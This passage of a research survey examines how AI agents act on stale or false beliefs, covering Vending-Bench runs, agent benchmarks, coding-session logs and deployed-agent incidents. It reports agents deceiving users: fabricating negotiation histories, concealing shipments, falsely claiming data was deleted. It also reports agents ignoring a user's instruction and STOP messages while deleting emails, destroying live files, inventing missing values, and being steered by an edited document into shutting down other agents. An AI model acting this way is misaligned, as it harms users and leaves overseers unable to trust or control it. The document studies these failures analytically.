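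GPT-4o writes the wholesalers' replies, using information about real companies. A formula determines sales from the price, the range of products, the day of the week, the season and the weather. Each tool call advances the clock by five minutes to five hours, and the agent can also skip to the next morning.

A run ends after 2,000 messages, or sooner if the agent can't pay the fee for ten days in a row. Most runs used about 25 million tokens and took 5 to 10 hours of real time. The context held only the latest 30,000 tokens, so most of the total must be text that the harness resent with each request. The agent could keep information for longer in a scratchpad, a store of named entries or a database searchable by meaning. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a long summary in its scratchpad every day but never read it back.

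The score is the agent's net worth, which is its cash plus its unsold goods at their purchase price. The table shows five of the nine models, with five runs each, and one person who played for five hours.

| Player | Mean net worth | Lowest net worth | Mean units sold | Fewest units sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 1,560 | 0 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 831 | 0 |
| Human (one run) | $844 | $844 | 344 | 344 |
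| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 375 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | $264 | 23 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 258 | 108 |

The same model could do very well in one run and collapse in the next. Sonnet increased its net worth in three of its five runs, and in at least one of the others it sold nothing. Net worth partly hides such collapses because an agent that does nothing loses only $2 a day, so a run that went wrong within weeks can still score $476.

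### An order that had not arrived

Sonnet's shortest run covered about 18 simulated days. It began to fail with a mistake that Backlund and Petersson found in most of the failed runs they examined. After placing an order, the agent receives a confirmation with an expected delivery date. On the morning of that date, it assumes the goods have arrived and tells its helper to stock the machine. But deliveries can come later in the day, so the storage is still empty and the helper reports errors. The agent could have waited for the arrival email or checked the storage again in the afternoon.

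Sonnet concluded instead that the system had failed. It also misremembered the rules, believing the business would end after ten days without sales. By message 190 it was searching for emergency contacts, and soon after it emailed an "Executive Team" for help. At message 245 it announced the business was closing.

The announcement changed nothing in the simulation, and the $2 fee continued. The agent treated the fee as theft rather than as evidence that the business was still open, and at message 359 it wrote to the FBI about a "cyber financial crime". When the harness prompted it to continue, it replied that the business was dead. It held this view for the remaining 685 messages, although by its own count it still had $476.

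In the first error, the agent read an expected date in an email and treated it as if it had seen the goods arrive. The date was accurate, so the error did not involve a stale observation. In the second, the agent believed that an announcement had closed the business, and it then explained away each new fee to fit that belief.

Claude 3.5 Haiku made the opposite mistake in one of its runs, believing that goods had not arrived when they had. It checked the storage once before the delivery, found it empty, and never checked again. Haiku accused the supplier of keeping the money and wrote every day with shorter deadlines, from 30 days down to one second. It eventually demanded $30,926.50 over an order worth $272.50. Checking the storage again would have corrected both Haiku's belief and Sonnet's.

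A few agents recovered. Gemini 2.0 Flash declared its business a failure at message 245. More than 800 messages later, it noticed that the delivery email was dated after its failed attempt to stock the machine, so it tried again and sold some goods. The worst run of o3-mini started with the same delivery error, but the agent then spent about 1,300 messages writing its tool calls as ordinary text, which the harness couldn't execute. Most of that run's loss came from this formatting fault rather than from a belief about deliveries.

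### Whether a full context caused the failures

Backlund and Petersson tested whether agents fail because their context has grown too long. For each model, they compared the average day on which the context reached its 30,000-token limit with the average day on which sales stopped. Sonnet's context was full after 51 days and its sales stopped after 102. For o3-mini the figures were 52 and 86, and for Haiku 32 and 8. The correlation between the two across the nine models was only 0.17. They conclude that the growing context cannot be the only cause of the failures.

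The correlation is weak evidence because it is based on only nine averages and depends heavily on one of them. Gemini 2.0 Pro stopped selling after 25 days, while its context took 111 days to fill. Without this model, the correlation rises to about 0.81. Even the higher correlation would not show that a full context causes failures, since a model that uses many messages per simulated day will tend to fill its context and stop selling early.

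The better argument against context length as the cause is that several models failed long after their context had stopped growing. However, once the context is full, the harness drops the oldest text at every step, so an agent whose sales stop on day 102 may have lost the record of an order on day 95. Forgetting could therefore still explain the failures.

In a smaller experiment, GPT-4o mini ran the business with context limits of 10,000, 30,000 and 60,000 tokens, and it did worse with the larger limits. This is some evidence that losing earlier text was not its main problem, since a larger context should have reduced that loss.

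### Later models in a harder version

The successor, Vending-Bench 2, simulates a full year and scores agents only on their final bank balance. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, it adds suppliers who try to exploit the agent, late or failed deliveries, and customers who demand refunds. On the leaderboard in *Vending-Bench 2* by Andon Labs, the company that runs both versions, GPT-6 Astra averages $15,515 and Claude Opus 5 averages $11,182. For *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Andon Labs ran three newer models six times each. GPT-6 Sol averaged $14,428, Grok 4.7 $10,537 and Claude Opus 5.5 $9,235. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000.

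The best models no longer seem to collapse as Sonnet did in 2025. The published margin for GPT-6 Astra's average over five runs is $1,074, whereas the standard error would be about $3,900 if one run had ended with nothing and the other four with equal amounts. Some of the improvement may come from the harness. *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, a summary of the benchmark, describes a context limit of 69,000 tokens and tools for notes and reminders.

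An agent can still make smaller errors about the state of its business in a profitable year. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* quotes Andon Labs on a run in which GPT-5.1 paid a supplier that had gone out of business. The agent may have relied on outdated information about the supplier, or it may never have checked whether the supplier was still operating.

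For the newest models, Andon Labs mainly reports dishonesty. Opus 5.5 made up price histories in negotiations, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok 4.7 concealed duplicate shipments. An agent can behave badly even when it knows what it has done. In a conference talk recorded by AI Engineer (2026), Andon Labs showed a passage in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly noted that it had promised a customer a $3.50 refund and not sent it, then considered keeping the money. These reports don't measure how often agents misjudged deliveries, so they don't show that the original error has disappeared.

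### An action that had no effect

A Vending-Bench run can go wrong in so many ways that two models rarely face the same decision. *MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) solves this problem by freezing a run just before the critical step. One of its tests measures whether an agent notices that its last action had no effect.

For part of this test, the researchers had Llama 3.3 70B carry out tasks in TheAgentCompany, a simulated software firm with a chat program. Another model, o4-mini, found the steps at which the agent switched from one colleague's chat to another's. The researchers then replaced the page the agent saw after the switch with the page from before it, as though the click had failed. They gave each of 13 models everything the agent would have had in its context at that point and asked for its next action.

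In one case, an agent has to tell two employees that their passwords are invalid. After messaging Mike Chen, it clicks to open Mark Johnson's chat, but the page still shows Mike's. If the agent overlooks this, it sends Mark's password to Mike, and it may later mistake Mike's new password for Mark's.

A judge model reads the agent's reasoning and action and gives one of three scores:

- 2 if the agent recognises that the action had no effect and adapts, for example by trying again;
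- 1 if it responds suitably without mentioning the failure;
- 0 if it continues as though the action had worked.

Zhang and colleagues publish each model's average score and share of zeros, which are enough to calculate the other two shares. The table gives the results for six models in percent.

| Model | Noticed and adapted (2) | Adapted without comment (1) | Continued regardless (0) |
|---|---|---|---|
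| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 57.7 | 21.8 | 20.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38.5 | 34.6 | 26.9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 52.6 | 10.2 | 37.2 |
| GPT-4o | 53.9 | 7.6 | 38.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 46.8 | 14.2 | 39.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 35.8 | 7.8 | 56.4 |

The share of zeros across all 13 models ranged from 20.5% to 56.4%. GPT-4o explicitly noticed the failure almost as often as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the two differed mostly in the middle column. Agents in that column often repeat the failed action as if for the first time. In an example from the paper, an agent types the same message to a colleague in two successive steps, with the same reasoning. Repeating the message works if the first attempt failed, but if the message had gone through and the page was only slow to update, the colleague would receive it twice.

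The researchers selected situations in which agents tend to go wrong, so these shares are not error rates for everyday work. The agent also gets only one action, so it can't notice the mistake a step later. The judge, o4-mini, matched human scores in 75.6% of 160 sampled cases from the whole benchmark. A zero may not always mean that the agent missed the failure, because the researchers also class as hallucination a case in which an agent recognised that it couldn't operate the chat and then filled a project plan with assumed salaries. All the models date from 2025 or earlier.

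### Repeated and forgotten steps

The most widely used figures on repeated steps come from MAST, a 2025 UC Berkeley taxonomy of failures in multi-agent systems. Expert annotators derived 14 types of failure from 150 recorded runs, and their labels agreed closely (Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). A language model then labelled more than 1,600 runs. Step repetition made up 15.7% of the failures and loss of conversation history 2.8%. The shares of the 14 types add up to 100%, so they are percentages of all failures rather than of runs.

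Anyone reading a log can see that an agent repeated a step, but they have to infer that it lost track of its history. Some repetitions may come from lost history without being labeled that way, so 2.8% probably underestimates how often agents forget.

Agents can repeat steps and still succeed. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST's labels to newer models and counted 86 cases of step repetition for GPT-OSS-120B and 36 for Gemini 3 Flash. Gemini repeated steps in a larger share of its successful runs (71%) than of its failed ones (59%). The paper suggests that some repetition is a natural part of exploring a problem.

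Which step the agent repeats matters more. In its best Vending-Bench run, Sonnet ordered 60 cans of Red Bull for $117. An agent that lost the record of such an order from its context might reread the supplier's price list, which would use a few more tokens and might show a new price. It might instead place the order again, spending another $117 while the first 60 cans were still on their way.

Programmers call an operation idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. Reading a file and setting a price to $2 are idempotent, but sending a payment or an email is not. An agent that is unsure whether it has paid can check its balance before it risks paying twice. Many payment services also accept a unique identifier with each request and ignore a second request with the same identifier. This protects an agent only if it reuses the identifier, which it may have forgotten along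 with the payment.

The original Vending-Bench score barely penalises duplicate orders because it values unsold goods at their purchase price. A second order for the same goods leaves net worth unchanged until the cash runs out. In the run with the highest net worth, Sonnet ordered new goods when the machine ran low instead of using those in its storage. Vending-Bench 2 no longer counts money tied up in unsold goods toward the score.

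### How long wrong beliefs last

Song and Cai (2027), in *World Model Science*, tried to measure how errors in an agent's beliefs about its environment develop from step to step. They used the log to infer what state the agent seemed to assume, then compared it with the true state recorded by the simulator or benchmark. They use the term "avalanche" for an unbroken series of steps in which the error stays above a fixed threshold. Their tasks include puzzles in which the agent must keep a table of attributes current, customer service for a simulated retailer, and household tasks in ALFWorld.

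The errors came in clusters. The retail tasks had more long runs of errors than independent errors with the same average frequency would have produced. A simple model with two states, right and wrong, explained much more of the pattern than assuming independent errors did. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent with a correct picture has a 2% chance of going wrong at each step, and that one with a wrong picture has a 20% chance of recovering. Its picture is wrong about 9% of the time, in runs that average five steps. If errors were independent and equally frequent, the runs would average only 1.1 steps.

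Such persistence is unsurprising when an agent keeps a running record, since a wrong entry stays wrong until something corrects it. It also fits the self-conditioning that Sinha and colleagues found in their running-total task. But agents in ALFWorld did not get stuck in their errors. Their estimated probability of leaving a state was 0.97 for wrong states and 0.82 for successful ones.

The most useful measurement for evaluators is the gap between an agent's score for taking valid actions and its score for having an accurate picture of its situation. At intermediate conclusions in GAIA's assistant tasks, the first score exceeded the second by 0.857 on a scale from 0 to 1. A check that each tool call is permissible would pass nearly all of these steps.

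Song and Cai interpret their results with concepts from physics, mainly self-organised criticality. The standard example is a sandpile that grows by itself until one more grain can set off an avalanche of any size. Avalanche sizes follow a power law, so large ones are rare but have no typical upper limit.

The data give little support to the comparison with a sandpile. In the retail tasks, two other curves fitted the avalanche sizes better than a pure power law. Collapse in the puzzles was highly predictable when the researchers added stress from outside (0.979 on a measure where 0.5 is chance), but a sandpile reaches its critical point on its own. Stress that arose naturally in the retail tasks predicted later errors only modestly (0.616), and task difficulty predicted them about as well. The largest avalanche grew from 7 to 490 as the puzzles got longer, but a short puzzle has no room for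 a long series of errors.

The paper concludes that there is no universal or sharply defined critical regime. It also doesn't name the models it tested, so readers can't tell whether the results apply to current ones. Its remaining finding is that errors often last for several steps, and the two-state model describes this without concepts from physics.

### What a simulated year leaves open

A simulator records the true stock, balance and deliveries at every moment, over a period that would be slow and expensive to observe in a real company. Evaluators could use this record to count the days on which an agent was wrong about what it had in storage, but Vending-Bench's published results include only totals and selected excerpts from runs. Some later simulations provide more detail. According to *AutoVend* (2026), which simulates vending machines at several sites, one benchmark with a simulated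 cross-border shop attributes gains and losses to individual actions.

A simulation's rules also affect how agents fail in it. The delivery error in Vending-Bench depends on goods arriving after the agent has started its day. If goods had always arrived overnight, the same agents would have failed less often, even if they still trusted expected dates. In a real company, a colleague might also have answered Sonnet's calls for help.

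Five runs per model is a small sample when results vary so much. Sonnet made money in three of five, which is compatible with a true success rate from about 15% to 95%. The comparison with people includes only one person.

A recent model also recognised the simulation. According to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese report on a post by Andon Labs, Claude Fable 5.2 remembered the Vending-Bench paper's description of how the program calculates sales. It suspected that supplier failures and customer complaints were staged, placed only small orders and came twelfth. Its suspicions were partly right, since the benchmark does include dishonest suppliers and bankruptcies. But an agent may respond differently to a supplier's bankruptcy if it thinks the bankruptcy is part of a test, so this result is a poor guide to how the model would handle a real one.

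Profits in a simulation may not carry over to real trade either. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, AI agents devise and run real businesses. One business, which sells funeral programmes, had made two sales and lost $503, and another had made four sales and lost $177. These figures don't show whether the agents lost track of their work or chose businesses that few customers wanted.

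## Stale information in recorded coding sessions

In most of the experiments with code, the researchers introduced the change themselves. Recordings of agents doing ordinary programming tasks show how much outdated text builds up without such intervention. These recordings are weaker evidence of harm because they usually can't be compared with a matching run that lacks the outdated text.

### What an agent holds just before an edit

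Yu and colleagues built TraceBench, a set of labelled moments from coding runs, alongside their context-cleaning system StateTape. They ran an unmodified Claude Code with Opus 4.8 on 48 tasks from SWE-EVO, a benchmark in which an agent develops a project from one version to the next. The reference solutions change a median of 21 separate passages, and the median run took 71 steps.

They cut each recording just before the agent began to edit, treating a series of consecutive edits as one moment. This gave 551 moments, of which they dropped 148 because the actions that followed included no edit they could match to the reference solution. The remaining 403 come from 43 of the tasks.

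To decide what the agent needed at each moment, a program listed the passages of the reference solution that the agent had not yet edited, and GPT-5.4 picked the one it was about to change. Code counted as needed if it was one of the following:

- the function or class that the agent was about to edit;
- a definition that the new code calls, imports or inherits from;
- existing code that has to stay consistent with the change;
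- an interface, base class, registry or schema that the change has to satisfy.

The held text is everything in the agent's context: file reads, edits, search results, command output and the agent's own messages. A program flagged records that a later edit had replaced, and GPT-5.4 used these flags to label records as stale. The averages below are the published totals divided by 403.

| Text at an average moment | Tokens | Share |
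|---|---|---|
| Held in the context | 18,100 | |
| Held but not needed | 13,300 | 73.4% of held text |
| Held, not needed and stale | 9,600 | 72.3% of unneeded text |
| Needed for the coming edit | 1,730 | |
| Needed but missing from the context | 1,010 | 58.5% of needed text |

Multiplying 73.4% by 72.3% gives about 53%, so roughly half of what the agent held was stale. The calculation relies on the paper's rule that a stale record is never needed.

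The counting method affects these shares. Each copy of a file counts separately, so if the agent read a file three times, one later edit can make all three copies stale. A record also counts once for each of the moments at which it was in the context, so long runs with many edits influence the totals most.

The context grew from 5,900 tokens before the first edit to 28,600 after the thirtieth, and the unneeded part grew from 4,400 to 23,000. The unneeded share rose only from about 74% to 80%. It was already high before the first edit, when nothing could be stale by the paper's definition, because an agent that explores a project reads a lot of code it won't use. A high share of unneeded text is therefore not in itself a sign of outdated information.

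Nobody has checked the labels by hand, and they cover one agent on one benchmark chosen for its many edits. Yu and colleagues don't claim that other harnesses would show the same shares. The labels would also mark some useful text as unneeded if the agent was working towards a different correct solution.

### Outdated text without an outdated belief

A stale record can lead an agent to make a mistake, but TraceBench doesn't record whether it did. In these runs, the agent had usually made the record stale itself, so its own newer version was normally in the context too. For example, when an agent has just fixed the bug that made a test fail, the old failure message is stale, but the agent is unlikely to believe that the test still fails.

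In the paper's main comparison, the same unmodified agent solved 58.3% of the 48 tasks. Large amounts of stale text evidently don't prevent an agent from completing long programming tasks, although some of the failures may have come from relying on stale text. Checking this would mean examining each faulty edit for signs that the agent used an old version of the code, such as a call with arguments that the function no longer accepts.

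The main agent is less likely to know about a change when one of its subagents made it. A subagent is a second agent that does part of the main agent's work, and only its final summary enters the main agent's context. If a subagent rewrites a file that the main agent has already read and doesn't mention this in its summary, the main agent has no record of the new version. TraceBench therefore leaves the subagents' own activity out of the held text, but the published figures don't report these cases separately.

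### Facts that an agent never read

The 58.5% of needed text that was missing may also overstate what the agent didn't know. A model can know a library from its training and edit code that uses it without reading the relevant file. Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *The Working Set of a Coding Agent*, define coherence debt with this in mind. For a single edit, it is the number of facts the edit requires that are neither in the agent's recent context nor in the model's memory from training:

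D = |C \ (R ∪ K)|

C is the set of required facts, R the set in the context and K the set in the model's memory. Suppose an edit depends on five facts. The agent has read two of them, and a third is in the model's memory. The debt is 2, the number of required facts in neither R nor K. Ignoring the model's memory would give a debt of 3.

Mohammadi and colleagues measured the effect of missing facts by removing them from small projects built for the purpose. Each project had eight groups of three files. Each group depended on one secret value stored in one of its files, and four tests depended on each value. To remove a value, they either deleted the file that held it or replaced the file's contents with a stub of the same length. The median run passed 32 tests with no values removed, 24 with two removed, 16 with four, 8 with six and 0 with all eight, so each missing value caused exactly the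 four tests that depended on it to fail.

Seven families of models had to update a program that uses Pydantic, a Python library for checking data, without access to any files. In 32 of 36 runs, they passed the same 53 of 79 tests. When the researchers renamed everything in the library to alter what the models could remember about it, 66 of 70 runs passed the same 24 tests. The models had evidently relied on similar memories of the real library, which a log of file reads would not have recorded.

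### Agents that fill the gap

When a required value was missing, agents often went ahead anyway. Some searched elsewhere in the project, and others guessed the value or left a placeholder. In one run, the agent created all eight missing files and continued with invented values.

With every value removed, Claude Opus reported in all eight runs that it could not proceed. Claude Fable did so in six of eight, Sonnet in two and Haiku in one. GPT-5 in the Codex harness did so in none of its eight runs, and GLM-5.2 in none of its six. These samples are small, but Haiku's rate was almost the same in a separate block of 96 runs (13.5%, compared with 12.5% in the first eight).

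This behaviour undermines measures that use reads to estimate what an agent knows. Mohammadi and colleagues had developed one such score, which measures how many of the files connected to an edited file the agent had read shortly before the edit, as a share of the total. When they deleted the required files and the agent wrote its own replacements, a simple version of the score counted the replacements as available information and gave a perfect 1.0. Excluding files the agent had written itself reduced the score to 0. The agent also tried to read the missing files more often as the researchers removed more facts, with attempts rising from 5.5 to 10 to 13, so a log with many read attempts can come from an agent that is looking for something it can't find.

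In the same paper's experiment with misleading information, agents wrote code in projects where existing code followed good practice, such as storing money as whole cents. Each project had a written standard that agreed with that code, a written standard that required a worse practice, or no written standard. Across ten runs per condition and 3,385 total decisions, agents chose the better practice 100% of the time with the correct standard, 33% with no standard and 0% with the bad one.

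Mohammadi and colleagues conclude that it is better to delete an outdated standard than to keep it. This goes further than the earlier study of instruction files, in which a stale line hardly affected how often agents fixed a bug. A command that points to a missing folder soon gives the agent a reason to look for the right one, whereas code that stores money as a decimal fraction still runs, so the agent isn't alerted to the problem. However, the standard was already wrong when the run started and didn't become outdated during it. An agent may also have understood the conflict but followed the standard as an instruction.

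### A score that failed on real repositories

Mohammadi and colleagues then applied their score to agents' attempts at SWE-bench Verified. From 397 scored attempts, they could recover 122 recordings with several edits. The score in the last quarter of a run separated successful from failed attempts no better than chance, with a result of about 0.49 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. An earlier version had reached 0.92, but only because one of its components used the outcome it was supposed to predict.

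The researchers report that their framework did not transfer to real repositories. One possible reason is that the models already knew these popular projects, so what they read mattered less. Another is that the score treats files as connected only if one imports the other. In the purpose-built projects, where the researchers knew the true connections, imports matched only 40% of them, and 60% of the connections inferred from imports were wrong.

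The null result is evidence about the score more than about the idea of coherence debt, because nobody knows the full set of facts that a real edit requires. The paper proposes a more detailed log in which the agent states before each edit which facts it is relying on and which file versions they come from. An evaluator could then distinguish an agent that used an old version from one that never read the file. The agent's statements would still need checking, since the agent may name the wrong facts.

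### How often users change the code

TraceBench covers only changes by the agent and its subagents. The largest source for changes by other people is *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), a collection of real sessions from open-source developers. The developers had installed Entire, which logs coding sessions and links them to commits, the saved versions in a project's history. The first release, in April 2026, had almost 6,000 sessions from about 200 repositories. By September, the collection had more than three times as many sessions, from 707 repositories.

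Tan and colleagues analysed these data to motivate SWE-Touch and found that 59.0% of sessions contain repository changes attributed to the user. This suggests that agents often share a project with the user, but it doesn't mean that the code changed while the agent was relying on it in all of those sessions.

When the developer makes a commit, Entire compares the committed code with temporary copies saved during the session and calculates how many lines came from the agent and how many from a person. These counts don't show whether the person wrote their lines before the agent first read the file, between two of its turns, or after it had finished.

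Baumann and colleagues sort sessions by who wrote the committed code. In the April release, the user wrote all of it in 22.7% of sessions, the user and the agent both contributed in 36.5%, and the agent wrote practically all of it in the remaining 40.8%. The first two groups add up to 59.2%, so the figure from Tan and colleagues probably counts much the same thing. If so, in more than a third of those sessions the agent contributed no committed code and only explained the project, helped with debugging or ran Git commands. The agent can still give a wrong answer based on an old read in such a session, but the commit contains no agent code that could conflict with the user's.

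The attribution is also least reliable in the cases most relevant here. Baumann and colleagues warn that if a user and an agent modify the same file at the same time, the log may contain inconsistent versions and attribute lines to the wrong author. According to Entire's documentation, the authorship of individual lines is also hard to preserve when developers combine or rewrite commits, or edit the agent's code by hand before committing it.

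Users probably make most of their changes between the agent's turns, because most turns leave little time for an edit. In the September data, the median Claude Code turn lasted about 20 seconds, 90% took less than a minute and a half, and only one in a thousand lasted longer than 55 minutes. If the user edits a file while reviewing the agent's work, the agent's earlier read of that file can become stale.

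### Deleted work and rejected edits

Baumann and colleagues also tracked the agents' code by replaying every recorded edit in order and comparing the result with the commit. In the April data, 44.3% of the agents' lines survived. Users deleted 42.2% before committing, and the agent or the user overwrote the other 13.5%. By September, the surviving share had risen to 59.4%.

When a user deletes an agent's code, the agent's record of that code becomes false. This matters only if the agent keeps working on the project with that record in its context, and many deletions may come at the end of a session. The calculation also covers only the 47.7% of sessions that the researchers could match clearly to commits. Sessions in which the user abandoned all the agent's work don't appear in SWE-chat, and about 16% of the sessions that do appear come from Entire's own repository.

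Rejected edits would be more direct evidence. Claude Code's editing tool returns an error when the text an agent tries to replace doesn't exactly match the file, and some of these errors must come from agents working from an old version. To count them, an evaluator would have to find the text in an earlier read of the file, because an agent can also trigger the error by misquoting code that hasn't changed. There is plenty of data for this count. SWE-chat's September release contains 279,413 edit calls, and *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) combines 5,785 SWE-chat sessions with 14,789 from another logging tool, SpecStory.

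The replay could help identify who made the change. It shows what each file would contain if only the agent had edited it, so a later read that returns something different would suggest an outside change since the previous read. But agents also edit files through scripts and shell commands, and Mohammadi and colleagues point out that the log doesn't record these as edits to particular files. Some apparent outside changes would therefore be the agent's own. A count of rejected edits would also miss any edit based on the old contents of a different file.

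## Reported incidents with deployed agents

Recorded coding sessions seldom include a serious loss, so the main sources are users' own accounts and the news stories based on them. An account is most useful when it shows what the agent believed, what was actually true, when the two began to differ, and which check would have revealed the mismatch.

The shop agent's belief about the free-shipping threshold was true when the agent formed it but later became outdated. If the agent had instead misread 100 as 1,000, the belief would have been false from the start, and no notice of a changed file would have alerted the agent to the error.

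### A folder that may never have existed

In July 2025, the product manager Anuraag Gupta lost files while trying out Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent. He had asked it to rename the folder it was working in and move that folder's files into a folder called "anuraag_xyz project". A Hacker News discussion of his account, copied on frontpage, quotes the request and parts of the agent's replies.

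The agent found that it couldn't rename the folder it was in. It then ran one command to create a new folder one level up and another to move everything there. That left some subfolders behind, so it tried to move them separately. Afterwards it couldn't find the new folder, and the project folder was empty. The agent concluded that the command to create the folder had "likely failed silently" and that it had misread the later moves as successful.

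If this is right, the agent relied on a folder that had never existed. Its belief was false from the moment the command failed, and listing the parent folder before moving any files would have shown this. But the agent repeatedly said it could see only inside the project folder, so its usual tools may not have allowed that check. In that case, the safe course was not to move files anywhere it couldn't confirm their arrival.

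It is less clear how the files disappeared. Gupta, who wrote his analysis with the help of AI, concluded that Windows had given each file the missing folder's name in turn, so that each one overwrote the last. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178* repeats this explanation, but several readers on Hacker News disputed it. One wrote that Windows refuses to move several files to a single file name, and another wrote that Windows creates the missing folder. A third pointed out that overwriting would have left one file with the folder's name, and that the output shows no such file.

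The reader who wrote that Windows creates the missing folder also suggested that the agent had moved the files there and later searched for the folder in the wrong place. If so, the agent first believed correctly that the folder existed, then wrongly decided that it didn't. The database links to what may be a full transcript of the session, which is better evidence on this point than the agent's explanation or Gupta's.

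### A lost instruction to wait

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, used the open-source agent OpenClaw to sort her email. In posts that Willison (2026) reproduces, she describes asking it to suggest emails to archive or delete, but "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked for weeks on a test inbox, according to Fortune (2026). The agent began deleting emails when she used it on her real inbox.

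A screenshot shows one command with a comment saying it would bin everything older than 15 February except items on the agent's keep list. Yue sent four messages between 6:00 and 6:03 pm, ending with "STOP OPENCLAW", but the agent carried on. She then ran to the computer hosting it and shut it down. Accounts of the damage vary. Fortune writes that the agent deleted the entire inbox, while the Particle.news headline is *Meta AI Safety Director Says OpenClaw Agent Deleted Hundreds of Emails*.

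Yue says the size of her inbox triggered compaction, which removed her condition. This is plausible because summaries often drop such conditions in experiments, and one experiment reproduced nearly the same sequence of events. However, there is little direct evidence, since the public accounts rest on Yue's statement and confirming her explanation would require the summary itself. CoClaw, an unofficial site about OpenClaw, notes that the product's documentation doesn't independently confirm her explanation.

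In a reply quoted in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue wrote that she had deleted every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find, but might have missed one. Such an instruction could have contributed to the incident even if compaction did remove her condition.

Compaction also doesn't explain why the agent ignored the messages Yue sent after the deletions had begun. The harness may have held them back until the model finished its current turn, or the model may have received them and continued anyway. The screenshot doesn't show which happened. According to Particle.news, the agent later admitted that it had violated its instructions, but it could have learned of those instructions again from her complaints.

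The agent wrongly believed that it was free to delete. Nothing suggests that it was wrong about the emails, and checking the inbox again would not have shown whether it had Yue's permission. It needed to reread her request or ask her. Her condition still applied when the agent lost it, so it was not outdated either.

According to *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), OpenClaw inserts certain files, such as the agent's operating instructions, into the context on every turn. A rule stored in one of these files would therefore survive compaction. OpenClaw also prompts the agent to save important information to its memory files before compaction, so the memory files of Yue's agent might show whether it ever saved her condition.

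### Linked folders treated as ordinary ones

In September 2026, a developer reported on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 live files in 103 seconds. The post has since disappeared, but two news articles describe it. According to TechRadar's *'I broke something'*, the developer wanted to repair software for analysing stock-options data and told the agent to work on copies and leave the originals alone.

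Ten of the 11 repair jobs went smoothly. The last was to rebuild a "mirror", a copy of the project for testing. The mirror contained 614 junctions, which look like ordinary Windows folders but lead to another location, in this case the live files. When the agent deleted the old mirror, it followed the junctions and removed about 55,550 files, only about 7,300 of which it was supposed to delete. It also destroyed the stored Git history, so the developer could not recover the contents of thousands of files, though he or she could still list their names.

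The other article, TechRadar's *'Do not let programs run commands on your machine'*, quotes an archived copy of the post and describes a different mistake. In this version, the project's own script couldn't refresh the mirror in place, so the agent wrote a cleanup script with a guard against deleting linked folders. The guard protected the junctions but not the folders nested below them. If so, the agent knew about the links but wrongly believed that its guard was enough.

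In both versions, the agent's belief was wrong from the start. The junctions already led to the live files when the agent began the cleanup, and nobody changed them. Looking at the mirror again might not have helped, because a junction looks like a folder. The agent needed to check where each folder led or count the files before deleting them. The old mirror should have held 7,332 files, so a count of 55,550 would have been more than seven times the expected number.

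Once the script was running, the agent's belief that the live files were intact did become outdated, because its own command was removing them. The agent discovered this afterwards and told the developer to "stop and read this. I broke something."

According to another Fortune story (2026), Claude Code users can require the agent to ask before it takes certain actions, but some prefer not to because it slows the work. A request for permission might not have prevented this loss, because the developer would have had to notice the gap in the script's guard before approving it.

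### Reports of success that the system contradicted

Shapira and colleagues ran six OpenClaw agents for two weeks with their own email accounts, file storage and access to the chat service Discord. Four agents used Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Twenty AI researchers interacted with them, often trying to make them misbehave. The study was designed to find weaknesses, not to estimate how common they are. The owners could inspect the agents' accounts and machines, which is an advantage over most incident reports.

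The clearest false report came from an agent called Ash. A researcher emailed it a made-up password and asked it to delete the email. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so after further pressure, and with the researcher's approval, it reset its own email setup and claimed the password was gone. Ash's owner opened the mailbox on the email provider's website and found the email still there.

The reset had affected only the software on Ash's machine, so the claim was never true. Ash could have discovered the error by checking the mailbox, but it had just cut off its own access. A day later it published an account of the episode that included the line "Nuclear options work". That post would have misled anyone who relied on it, including Ash in a later session.

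In another case, a researcher objected that Ash had published their name. Ash removed researchers' names from its memory files and said "the record is gone". The names were still in the current session's conversation history, and Ash later acknowledged in a private chat that it knew the researcher. Searching the memory files would have confirmed the deletion without revealing the remaining copy.

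A researcher posing as an outsider trying to extract private data asked an agent called Jarvis for all the emails from a 12-hour period, and it listed six. When the researcher asked it to cross-check, Jarvis corrected its answer and returned the complete list of 18, which exposed more private data.

An agent named Flux mistook its own earlier Discord messages for those of a second copy of itself and began posting its source code publicly to compare the two. It recognized the mistake after about six minutes.

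### Changes made by other people

None of these losses is a well-documented case of an agent causing damage because it failed to notice an outside change during a task. The closest case in the Hacker News discussion is a near miss. A commenter wrote that Claude had tried to reset a code repository to its last saved version without checking whether all the unsaved changes were its own. If the user had edited a file in the meantime, the reset would have erased that work. The comment doesn't mention such an edit, so it shows a missing check rather than an outdated belief.

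*Agents of Chaos* does include a case in which a researcher edited a document without telling the agent, but the agent read the new version. The researcher had persuaded the agent, Ash, to write a "constitution" for its Discord server with him and to keep a link to it in its memory. He could still edit the document online, and he later added "holidays" with special rules, including one on which agents were supposed to make other agents shut down. When someone reminded Ash to check the constitution, it read the current text and tried to make other agents shut down.

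Ash was right about what the document said, but its assumption that this was still the document it had agreed to was arguably out of date. Rereading would have prevented the shop agent's mistake, but here the attack worked because Ash reread the document. To notice this, Ash would have had to compare the new text with the version it had helped to write, or find out who had changed it.

The lack of a clear case here doesn't show that outside changes rarely cause harm. When an agent overwrites a colleague's correction, the result looks like an ordinary edit, and the colleague may blame a careless merge. To document the cause, someone would need a record of what the agent originally read, when the colleague made the change, and what the agent did afterward.

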